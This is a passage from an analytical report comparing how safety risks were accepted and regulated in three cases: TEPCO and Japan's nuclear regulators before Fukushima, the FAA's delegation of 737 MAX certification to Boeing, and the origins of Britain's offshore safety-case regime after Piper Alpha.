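Reformers can answer that review time is limited and that NRC spends too much of it on trivia. NRC cites the construction of two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, where it had to approve some design changes that may not have mattered to safety. Nieh concedes that the benefits will depend on staff skills and on how well NRC manages the new programmes. If inspectors had had fewer minor amendments to process, they might have looked harder at the boric acid on the Davis-Besse reactor head in April 2000, or NRC might have employed fewer inspectors.

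## Fukushima and the Japanese nuclear regulator

Japan's regulator knew for about five years that a tsunami could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi, but it never issued a binding instruction to address the danger. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the NRC drafted a shutdown order and then negotiated. The Japanese state formally approved the risk through permits, safety guidelines and inspections, but the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), decided how much to do about it, and the regulator accepted its decisions.

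On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and diesel generators started powering the pumps that cool the fuel, which stays dangerously hot after a shutdown. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the generators, the seawater pumps and much of the wiring. The fuel in three reactors melted, and the government ordered nearly 150,000 people to leave. Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up its first independent commission of inquiry, NAIIC, which interviewed 1,167 people. The commission concluded in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) that the accident was "manmade".

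### Who regulated TEPCO

The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) wrote the guidelines, and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) enforced them. NISA was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. The NSC had started inside the Science and Technology Agency, which the government created in the 1950s to help build the nuclear industry. In *Examining Regulatory Capture*, Kurokawa and Ninomiya (2018) argue that regulation depended on industry interests from the start. Kurokawa chaired NAIIC, so the paper is more a restatement of NAIIC's view than an independent assessment.

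Japanese law also did not require owners to bring old plants up to new guidelines. The government had permitted Units 1 to 3 in the late 1960s, based on the seismology of the time, and NSC later tightened its guidelines. NISA could ask for a "back-check", in which an owner assessed its plant against the new guideline, but it left any upgrade to the owner's discretion. American law lets the regulator order upgrades, although it includes cost tests.

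### A 15.7-metre wave

TEPCO estimated the largest tsunami it expected using a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in February 2002. The method assumed that no major tsunami earthquake, the kind that raises an unusually large wave, would occur off Fukushima. But in July 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion said that such an earthquake, of about magnitude 8, could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. NAIIC later found that power companies had been improperly involved in choosing the Society's method, and that NISA had accepted it as a standard without examining it.

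In 2006 NSC revised its seismic guideline, and NISA asked every owner for a back-check, which had to cover tsunami as well as shaking. TEPCO's final report was due in June 2009. NAIIC found that from 2006 NISA and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, and that any wave higher than the Society's estimate might disable the seawater pumps and damage a reactor core.

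TEPCO's next steps became public only in court, years after the official inquiries had finished. Okuyama (2026) reconstructs them from the trial records in *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter of a ten-year review by a Japanese think tank. Around December 2007, TEPCO's civil engineers decided to adopt the government headquarters' view. The following spring, calculations based on that view gave a wave height of up to 15.7 metres at a site 10 metres above the sea. The engineers began to study a breakwater and a seawall. On 31 July 2008, Sakae Muto, the second most senior manager in the nuclear division, decided to keep the old design height and ask the Society of Civil Engineers to research the matter. The engineers' group manager saw this as "buying time". Another manager later admitted to prosecutors that there were no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers.

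TEPCO describes the 2008 figures as trial calculations on hypothetical assumptions, because nobody had yet settled on a model of the earthquake that would cause the tsunami. That is a reasonable description of the science. But TEPCO says it requested such a model in June 2009, almost a year after Muto's decision and in the month when the final back-check was due.

In July 2009 the civil engineers proposed a joint team to work on countermeasures. A manager from another group asked how they could approach equipment makers, who were already busy, with an undetermined water level. The level was undetermined because TEPCO had sent the question out for study, and the company did not act on the proposal.

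NISA accepted an interim back-check report on one reactor, Unit 5, that covered the reactor building and only seven of its many other safety installations. TEPCO had announced that it would leave tsunamis to the final report, which it then postponed on its own authority from June 2009 to January 2016. NISA knew about the delay but issued no specific demand. It published nothing about its evaluation of the plant's tsunami defences and kept no records of it, so outsiders could not object.

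Using the Society's work, TEPCO put the chance of a tsunami above the design height at around 1 in 10,000 per year and concluded that the risk was not high. The figure appears in *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the government inquiry's report. Over 40 years, it comes to about 1 in 250. If most such waves damaged a core, this hazard alone would cause about 100 core damage accidents per million reactor-years. NRC staff become reluctant to allow any meaningful increase in risk when the total from all hazards exceeds that level. NAIIC called TEPCO's calculation biased. It also found that TEPCO had elsewhere justified waiting by arguing that probabilistic methods were too uncertain to act on.

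By February 2011, a NISA examiner had told TEPCO that the agency might issue an instruction, depending on what the earthquake headquarters said in its next evaluation. On 3 March, TEPCO's engineers met the officials drafting that evaluation and asked them to change a passage that could imply that earthquakes like a great one in the ninth century had struck repeatedly. Okuyama reports that a new draft five days later included a sentence about insufficient data. The government inquiry found that the version published in November did not reflect TEPCO's request, but this does not contradict Okuyama's account, because officials had completely rewritten the evaluation after the disaster.

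### Thirty minutes without power

A station blackout is the loss of both grid power and the plant's own backup AC power. In 1990 the government told designers they need not consider blackouts of 30 minutes or longer, according to The Japan Times' *Nuclear power plant collusion* (2012). Other countries had required plants to prepare for long blackouts, so in 1991 NSC set up a working group to reconsider. The group included officials from TEPCO and Kansai Electric, another nuclear operator.

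The Japan Times' *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012) reports that in October 1992 NSC's secretariat asked the utilities to "write a composition" on why nobody needed to plan for blackouts longer than 30 minutes. TEPCO replied that "sufficient safety will be secured" if operators controlled their plants properly. NSC adopted TEPCO's argument and imposed no requirement. Its chairman apologised after the document came to light. NAIIC gives a nearly identical account, probably of the same episode, but names NISA as the regulator. The commission had to use its legal powers to get the evidence because NISA had not responded to several requests.

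This was the opposite of challenge, because the regulator already had its conclusion and asked the operator to supply the reasons.

NSC treated severe accidents in general the same way. In 1991 one of its panels left the countermeasures to the operators' "technical competency" and said that the authorities should not regulate the details. Some of the equipment the operators then installed for severe accidents was weaker than their everyday equipment. The plans also covered only failures inside the plant, such as operator error, and left out earthquakes and tsunami. Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired several official panels, told the government inquiry that methods for analysing earthquake risk had become good enough to use. He had meant to introduce them in the second round of ten-yearly safety reviews. His committee on safety goals did not discuss tsunami.

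NISA also failed to pass on emergency measures that NRC had ordered at American plants after the attacks of 11 September 2001. NAIIC thought the measures might have prevented the accident if TEPCO had adopted them. In 2010 the regulators began to favour compulsory rules on severe accidents, and the Federation of Electric Power Companies, the industry's lobby group, pressed them to slow down. The companies feared lawsuits and upgrades that would interrupt their reactors' operation.

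According to TEPCO's analysis, fuel damage in Unit 1 began a little over three hours after the tsunami. The emergency manual was written for operators with working instruments, but the instruments had failed. Workers tried to vent the reactor by torchlight, using a manual with missing diagrams.

### A decision that nobody owned

TEPCO made both of these choices, but it did not have to treat them as its own. An independent inquiry in 2012, which Okuyama quotes, observed that power companies could say "we kept the standards the government told us". At its central risk meetings, TEPCO considered loss of public trust and lower running time but never listed a severe accident, on the grounds that a different department dealt with nuclear safety. NISA, in turn, could say that the operator was responsible for the plant. This kind of approval may be worse than open self-acceptance, because the operator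 makes the decision but can use the government's approval to deflect blame.

The law did not fully resolve this afterwards either. Suzuki explains in *Creating the “shape of this country”*, the conclusion of the ten-year review, that nuclear operators are liable for damage unless an "abnormally large natural disaster" causes it. Some people proposed using that exception, but TEPCO eventually took responsibility. The state then took a majority stake in TEPCO, which supports the argument that the worst accidents cost more than a company can pay. A criminal court acquitted the managers because it did not accept that they could have predicted a huge tsunami.

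### Was it capture?

NAIIC called the relationship between the regulator, NISA, and the operator, TEPCO, a typical case of regulatory capture. Nuclear Engineering International, summarising NAIIC's findings, wrote that NISA "basically allowed TEPCO to regulate itself".

The theory of regulatory capture goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries tend to obtain regulation that serves them. A firm has much more at stake in the rules that govern it than any member of the public does, so it tries harder to shape them. Suzuki's version puts more weight on knowledge, because operators know the plant and the technology better than the regulator does and can use this to weaken the rules. On Stigler's account, the remedy is to keep the regulator away from the industry's influence. If Suzuki is right, the regulator also needs to know more, and the firms hold much of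 that knowledge.

Showing that a regulator was captured, and not just weak, requires identifying a public interest that the rules should have served, showing that the rules or their enforcement moved away from it, and showing that the industry's actions helped cause that shift. The public interest is clear here, since the 2006 guideline already required protection against tsunami.

Tsunami enforcement plainly slipped when TEPCO postponed its report from 2009 to 2016, but the industry's part in this is less clear. Power companies had influenced the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' tsunami assessment method, which is evidence that the industry played a part. But TEPCO decided on the delay by itself, and NISA may have allowed it for reasons that had little to do with pressure. NISA had no legal power to force an upgrade, and it may not have had the staff to dispute wave models.

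The industry's influence is clearer in the rules on power loss, because NSC used TEPCO's argument. But the secretariat had asked for the text, which suggests agreement between the two organisations more than pressure on a reluctant regulator. NAIIC's explanation is that both had promised the public that nuclear power was safe, and that any new requirement would have invited lawsuits or shutdowns. The lobbying from 2010 fits the definition best, because the regulators were moving towards compulsory rules and the industry opposed them for reasons other than safety. It is doubtful that new rules would have been in force by March 2011 even without the lobbying.

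Regulatory capture explains the severe accident rules fairly well. The record shows that the regulator deferred to the operator on tsunami risk, but its reasons for doing so are less certain.

### Other explanations

The science was unsettled. The government inquiry interviewed seismologists and found that almost none had expected a magnitude 9 earthquake, and that they had been split on whether a tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima. In 2006 the Central Disaster Management Council, which plans for disasters of every kind, left such an earthquake out of its work. Its secretariat explained that including one would create a legal duty to prepare, which required persuasive grounds. The Council ran no reactors and had no obvious reason to favour TEPCO, so a wholly independent nuclear regulator might also have hesitated in 2008.

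This defence may excuse misjudging the height of the wave, but it is a poor excuse for being unprepared for a loss of power. Being able to cool fuel for days without electricity gives a plant some protection whatever causes the blackout, and that was clear without settling the argument about the Japan Trench.

The regulator's lack of expertise is another explanation, although NAIIC treated it as a cause of capture rather than an alternative to it. TEPCO had a similar problem. Masao Yoshida, who headed the department that oversaw the civil engineers, later admitted to being "almost an amateur" on the subject. The engineers had so little access to senior managers that their group manager encouraged them to take up smoking so they could talk to people in the smoking room. The case for self-acceptance rests on the operator's superior knowledge, but at TEPCO a small group with no authority held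 that knowledge.

Staff rotation could have weakened NISA further, since officials who change jobs every few years have little time to master a subject. Rotation is at best a partial explanation, because it does not account for the request to write a composition. NAIIC addressed a related problem by recommending a strict "no-return rule" for the new regulator's staff, so that they would not have to worry about a future career in a ministry that promoted nuclear power.

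Kurokawa has put much of the blame on Japanese culture, especially obedience and a reluctance to question authority. This seems too broad, because whether a Japanese plant had a wall depended on its owner. The Japan Atomic Power Company, which answered to the same regulator as Fukushima's owner, had built protective walls at its Tokai Daini plant in response to warnings, and that plant escaped a severe accident.

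### The new regulator

In September 2012 the government replaced NISA and NSC with a single Nuclear Regulation Authority under the Ministry of the Environment, separate from the officials who promoted nuclear power. New requirements that took effect in July 2013 covered terrorism and introduced back-fitting, which required owners of old plants to meet new standards. The Cabinet Office's *FY2019 Summary of Countermeasures for the Accident* cites a provision requiring the Cabinet to report to the Diet every year on its response to NAIIC.

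Kurokawa and Ninomiya called these changes cosmetic. They complained that the Diet had barely monitored the new Authority, and that the lower house had called NAIIC's members to only one hearing. Kurokawa was judging the response to his own recommendations, but a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency also found in January 2016 that Japan's inspection rules were too inflexible. Its leader, Philippe Jamet, said inspectors should be able "to go where they want" at any time.

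The record on restarts is more favourable to the reform. Japanese reactors needed the Authority's approval to run again. By 2020 nine had restarted and the Authority had approved six more plants, according to Funabashi's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*. Two of the nine, Sendai 1 and 2, were idle again because they did not comply with the new safety regulations, even though the Authority had cleared them. NISA, by contrast, had let TEPCO postpone a safety report by more than six years while its reactors kept running. This difference is hard to reconcile with calling the reform "cosmetic". Courts had also become a check, halting reactors at Takahama and Ikata after the Authority approved them.

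### Regulation as homework

The main criticism in the ten-year review is almost the reverse of NAIIC's. Suzuki argues that the Authority sets "homework" by listing requirements, and that once the operator completes them, everyone regards the plant as safe. This gives the operator little reason to look for dangers not on the list. Suzuki thinks this replaces the old safety myth with a new one, because the regulator now has to foresee everything. Local governments treat evacuation plans the same way, as documents to submit for a pass.

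Suzuki would prefer the regulator to set an objective, such as preventing harm to residents, and leave the method to the operator. This is close to Britain's goal-setting regime. Tsuyoshi Shiina, a former member of NAIIC's secretariat, cites American regulation as the model, which is odd given that the Three Mile Island inquiry complained about rule-following.

The evidence for the homework theory is thin. It comes largely from interviews, including one with a TEPCO executive, and operators have an interest in lighter rules. George Apostolakis, a former NRC commissioner, told the review that the Authority was "really killing the industry", but high costs do not show that operators have stopped thinking. The theory also fits poorly with the old regime. In 1991, NSC expressly left severe accidents to the operators' judgement, and they did very little about them.

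The review's argument about isolation is stronger. To prove its independence, the Authority reduced its contact with operators and held its discussions with them in public. Its first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, defended the public discussions, saying that people would distrust private meetings and that operators "couldn't say anything peculiar" in front of an audience. Suzuki replies that an operator nobody trusts will not propose a rule change in public, even one that would make its plant safer. Suzuki suggests adopting the "dynamic supervision" used by Japan's financial regulator, which discusses future problems with banks before they breach a standard.

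That would give the Authority more of the operators' knowledge, but frequent, friendly contact also led NSC to ask TEPCO for a composition. NAIIC proposed allowing meetings but making the regulator keep and publish minutes. Such openness may be difficult to sustain. Japanese newspapers reported in 2020 that the Authority's commissioners had met their own officials in private to settle its policy on volcanic ash at Kansai Electric's plants before discussing it in public.

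## The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated aircraft certification

Japan's nuclear regulator let TEPCO regulate itself without ever formally deciding to, but US law explicitly allows something similar in aviation. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, can appoint a manufacturer's employees to check the manufacturer's designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing employees did much of this checking on the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017. One MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Between the crashes, the FAA estimated how many more MAXs would crash if the problem wasn't fixed, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

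### What the FAA approves

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of a design. The manufacturer also needs approval to produce the aircraft, and each finished aeroplane needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is fit to fly.

To get a type certificate, the manufacturer must show that its design complies with the regulations, and the FAA must find that it does, which is called a finding of compliance. The FAA is ultimately responsible for the safety of new designs, whoever does the checking, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation.

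The main safety rule for an airliner's systems limits how often a failure may happen according to how much harm it could do. A "catastrophic" failure, one that would probably destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean no more than once in a billion flight hours. The usual limit is once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure and once in 100,000 hours for a "major" one, which significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload.

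In a made-up example, a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours, and a system that relies on it alone then malfunctions. The design barely meets the limit if that malfunction is classed as major, but exceeds the limit by a factor of 10,000 if it is classed as catastrophic. A second sensor would solve the problem if the system acted only when both agreed. If the sensors fail independently, both would be wrong in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

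The class that an engineer chooses therefore matters a lot, and it often depends on how the engineer expects the pilots to respond. The same fault may be major if the crew corrects it in a few seconds and catastrophic if they hesitate.

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth variation. Boeing therefore needed only an amended type certificate, for which the FAA's review concentrates on the changes and what they affect. The FAA also excused the MAX from having a modern system that helps pilots prioritise warnings, after Boeing argued that installing one would be impractical and expensive.

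Experts who spoke to a special committee set up by the Secretary of Transportation said that a full review would not have made the aircraft safer, but a Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this conclusion was "utterly incorrect". The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel commissioned by the FAA after the crashes, warned that a review limited to changes could miss their effect on the whole aircraft, including its crew.

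### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers, some of them employed by manufacturers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a whole company. An experienced company such as Boeing then appoints and manages its own representatives, with little FAA involvement.

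During the MAX programme, the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were called authorised representatives. Boeing paid and supervised them, which created a conflict of interest. Licensed private verifiers, which have since been suggested for AI, would only partly avoid this conflict. Boeing managers and advisers also stood between the representatives and the FAA's technical experts. The FAA wanted this buffer because its experts were receiving too many inquiries.

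Boeing had about 1,500 authorised representatives. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. That is about one engineer for every 62 representatives. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General counted slightly fewer FAA staff. The ratio alone does not prove over-delegation, because the FAA's engineers were never supposed to repeat every check. But they needed to know which checks to repeat, and the review doubted that they had enough people or experience to do this.

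The FAA also delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the programme went on. In 2013 Boeing had 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks, about a third. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had 79 of 91, 87 per cent. That share may not have been unusual. The Inspector General found that in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, though the two percentages may not measure the same things.

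The FAA designed ODA so that companies would handle well-understood, low-risk designs while its own staff concentrated on anything new or critical to safety. This division of work fails if the FAA does not recognise that something is new.

### How MCAS got through

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

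Boeing had early evidence that an MCAS malfunction could be deadly. In November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. One slow reaction does not settle how a failure should be classified, but it called into question the assumption behind Boeing's analysis. Boeing still did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny. It expected pilots to deal with a malfunction, although most did not know the system existed.

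The test result appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorised representatives knew about it. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them did.

In June 2013 Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, calling it a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". The employees decided to keep using the name inside the company but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. An authorised representative agreed. Boeing's lawyer later wrote to the committee that the meeting had simply decided to keep the name MCAS, leaving out the decision about how to describe it to outsiders.

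Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid extra pilot training. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, it would have had to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million on this contract alone.

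In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design. Boeing also left out of its analysis a double failure in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings, because it judged the combination extremely improbable. This omission follows the rule on severity and likelihood, but the rule also covers single failures, and false readings from one sensor were enough to trigger MCAS in both crashes.

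In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed, so that the MAX would meet the FAA's requirements for how an aircraft behaves near a stall. Boeing did not then repeat its analysis of single and multiple failures. Within hours of the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual, and the FAA agreed. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

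That June, MCAS worked against a test pilot who was trying to trim the aircraft. An authorised representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings, but colleagues discounted them. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but added that a pilot who kept resisting MCAS might gradually end up with the aircraft badly out of trim, which is close to what happened in both crashes.

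Knowledge of the redesign inside the FAA depended on the office:

| FAA office | Its part in the MAX | What it knew of the 2016 redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Pilot training; agreed to remove MCAS from the manual | Nothing until after the first crash |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Oversaw Boeing's representatives; had delegated the MCAS certification work | Nothing until after the first crash |
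| Aircraft Certification Office | Its test pilots took part in flight tests | Knew, but did not tell the other offices |

The FAA originally kept the review of MCAS's safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought FAA specialists would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the pilots' other controls if they had known all the details of the system. This is plausible, but a flaw is easier to spot once it has caused a crash. Some FAA staff also knew about the redesign and did not raise an alarm.

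Knowledge was scattered within Boeing too. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the redesign, told committee staff that he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to react. Teal had plenty of authority but lacked these facts, whereas the TEPCO engineers who held the crucial knowledge had little influence. His case weakens the argument that the company should decide because it knows most.

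### Compliant and not safe

Boeing and the FAA both suggested after the crashes that the MAX's certification had complied with FAA regulations. Peter DeFazio, the House committee's chairman, said, as Good Morning America reported, "The problem is it was compliant and not safe, and people died." The committee considered the regulatory system "fundamentally flawed" because a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in less than five months.

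Two crashes so early in the life of a small fleet far exceed the one catastrophe per billion flight hours that the rule allows. The MAX may not have met the rule at all, since its compliance depended on an assumption about pilots that Boeing's own test had contradicted. If it did not, the rule was sound, but nobody with the power to enforce it had checked the assumption.

The MAX had an alert to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but Boeing discovered in August 2017 that it did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing planned to wait until 2020 to fix it, and an authorised representative consented. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. These aircraft did not comply with the regulations because the alert was part of the approved design, even though the FAA did not consider it necessary for safety. The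 software that could crash the aircraft had nevertheless passed certification.

### Fifteen more crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after it took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. A false reading from one sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, when a third pilot who happened to be in the spare cockpit seat worked out the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser.

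In early November, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots advisories about the malfunction without mentioning MCAS. The FAA had named MCAS in a draft and then deleted the reference. Boeing explained the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

FAA staff then estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unfixed, using the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. In December they concluded that there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. That is about 193 deaths per crash, slightly more than the 189 on the Lion Air flight, so FAA staff apparently assumed nearly full aircraft and no survivors. The estimate also depended on how large the fleet would become, how long it would fly, how often a sensor would fail, and how often pilots would then lose control.

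If 4,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would fly 360 million hours in all. Fifteen crashes in that time would be one every 24 million hours, roughly 40 times the limit of one per billion hours for catastrophic failures. A different fleet size would change the multiple, but no realistic fleet would bring the rate near the limit.

The FAA accepted only the risk of a crash before Boeing finished the new software, not the risk of all 15 crashes. By the agency's own estimate, this interim risk could look small. A fleet of 300 aircraft would fly about 225,000 hours in three months. At one crash every 24 million hours, the chance of another crash in that time would be about 1 in 100, which works out to roughly two expected deaths. Grounding the fleet would have been expensive and disruptive, and an official could have made a respectable case for waiting.

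But that argument holds only if the estimate was about right, and the Lion Air crash was already evidence that it was too low. Boeing had delivered fewer than 250 aircraft in the 17 months since the MAX entered service. On the same assumptions, they had flown about half a million hours, so the chance of a crash that early would have been about 1 in 50 if the estimate was right. The near-disaster on the previous flight, when the crew also struggled and needed a third pilot, made it harder to attribute the crash to bad luck. If pilots were much less likely to cope than the FAA thought, the risk over three months was much larger.

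The FAA also had cheaper options than grounding the aircraft. It could have named MCAS in its directive and required simulator training on the malfunction until the new software was ready. Under Britain's ALARP test, an operator would have struggled to justify omitting these measures.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. A false sensor reading had triggered MCAS four times. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. Between the crashes, the FAA had repeatedly said that it lacked the data to justify a grounding, although its own staff had forecast 15 crashes.

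It is also unclear who had accepted the risk. In December 2019 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety and the official most obviously answerable for the decision, told committee staff that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the NRC's staff had at least negotiated a date and recorded their reasons.

### The defence of delegation

According to Good Morning America, Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator in 2019, said the certification system was not broken but could improve. Aviation authorities around the world delegate certification work because a manufacturer's engineers know their product best and aircraft have become too complex for a government to check every part. Without delegation, the FAA would need far more engineers and would have to hire many of them from the companies it regulates.

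The safety record is the most persuasive part of this defence. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating 10.5 to 11 million flights a year. Fatalities per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95 per cent in about 20 years. If delegation were as dangerous as critics say, those figures should have been worse.

Yet the record cannot show how much certification contributed, because pilots, maintenance, air traffic control and airline management also affected it. The record covers only American airlines, and neither MAX that crashed belonged to one. Many of the aircraft in the record were also older designs that the FAA had certified before it adopted ODA.

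The new designs certified under ODA have a worse record. The FAA certified Boeing's 787 Dreamliner in 2011 and grounded it in January 2013, after batteries on two aircraft caught fire or gave off smoke. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had failed to notice. The problems with the 787 and the 737 MAX do not prove that ODA caused them, and the House committee did not examine how ODA worked at other manufacturers.

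The expertise argument also depends on the company's experts being able to speak freely. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that representatives under the older one had a strong reason to decide as the FAA would, because "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" otherwise. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, unions representing FAA staff warned that a company with a large financial incentive would not always make proper findings. The unions had an interest in keeping work inside the FAA, but their prediction proved fairly accurate.

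Taking certification work back from Boeing would not necessarily have led the FAA to make safer decisions. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour on a rudder cable on the MAX and on lightning protection on the 787. It described the FAA's relationship with Boeing as regulatory capture. In an FAA survey, 56 per cent of respondents from the certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff surveyed across the wider safety organisation responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. But if the survey is even roughly accurate, an FAA with more engineers might still have approved MCAS.

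### Delegation after the crashes

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which added requirements for safety assessments and for studying how crews respond to an aircraft's systems. The Act also required an expert panel to review delegation. In its statement *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations. Forty-four were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. This suggests that the panel thought Boeing needed to make many of the changes, although the count doesn't measure how important each recommendation was.

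Separately, the FAA had withdrawn Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024, while the FAA was still issuing the MAX's certificates itself, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused door opening, blew out of a new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The FAA had certified this badly built aircraft as fit to fly, so taking back the delegated task had not been enough to catch the fault. The FAA then limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*, Reuters). It raised the limit to 42 in 2025 and supported Boeing's move to 47 in May 2026.

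In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for both models in alternate weeks. This allowed a rare direct comparison between a company and its regulator doing the same job. In July 2026 the FAA said production quality findings had been "comparable" whether it or Boeing issued the certificates, and it returned the authority to Boeing in full. AP's *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes* (2026) also reported the change.

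The comparison has limits as an experiment. Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was comparing the results, so it had good reason to be careful. Eight months is too short to learn much about rare defects, and the FAA's statement gave no figures. Most importantly, the comparison tested whether finished aircraft matched their design, whereas the fault in MCAS was in the design itself. The FAA says it will continue its inspections and audits. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Shepardson that the aim was not to soften requirements but to be "more collaborative in the decision-making process". That may help the FAA learn what Boeing's engineers know, as long as it can still refuse their requests.

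The FAA certified the MAX 10, the largest version of the 737 MAX, on 20 October 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was the first airliner to meet all of the new law's requirements, after nearly 1,000 test flights. It has an enhanced angle-of-attack system intended to deal with the problems behind the two crashes. Boeing still needs the FAA's agreement to expand production. In November, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that Boeing had to complete an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from its new 737 production line.

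The MAX 10's approval also triggered deadlines for older aircraft. From October 2027, any newly certificated 737 must have the improved protections against false angle-of-attack readings, and pilots must be able to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Existing MAX aircraft have until October 2029. They already fly with revised MCAS software, so the remaining risk should be much smaller than the risk the FAA estimated in 2018. Still, for up to three years, the FAA is again letting passengers fly on aircraft that lack an improvement it has decided those aircraft should have.

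## Offshore safety cases in Britain after Piper Alpha

In Britain, the operator of an offshore oil or gas platform decides how to control the risk and accepts the risk that remains. HSE, the workplace safety regulator, examines the operator's reasoning before production starts. The government set up this system after a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 men. The system is almost the reverse of the one used for the 737 MAX, in which the FAA kept the final decision and delegated most of the checking to Boeing.

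### Too much law

The thinking behind the system came from factories and mines on land. A committee under Lord Robens, who had run the nationalised coal industry, reported on British workplace safety law in June 1972. It wrote that perhaps the law's most fundamental defect was that there was "too much law". As Paterson (2011) explains in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, the committee thought the mass of detailed rules gave people the impression that safety was the government's job. It also found that much of the law had little to do with real problems, and that having a separate regulator for each industry made regulation incoherent. It wanted "a more effectively self-regulating system". Parliament responded with the general duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and a single regulator, HSE.

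The claim that detailed rules lead firms to leave safety to the state is plausible but hard to test, because firms under such rules usually differ from others in many ways. A simpler objection, drawn from experience in the North Sea, is that detailed rules take a long time to write.

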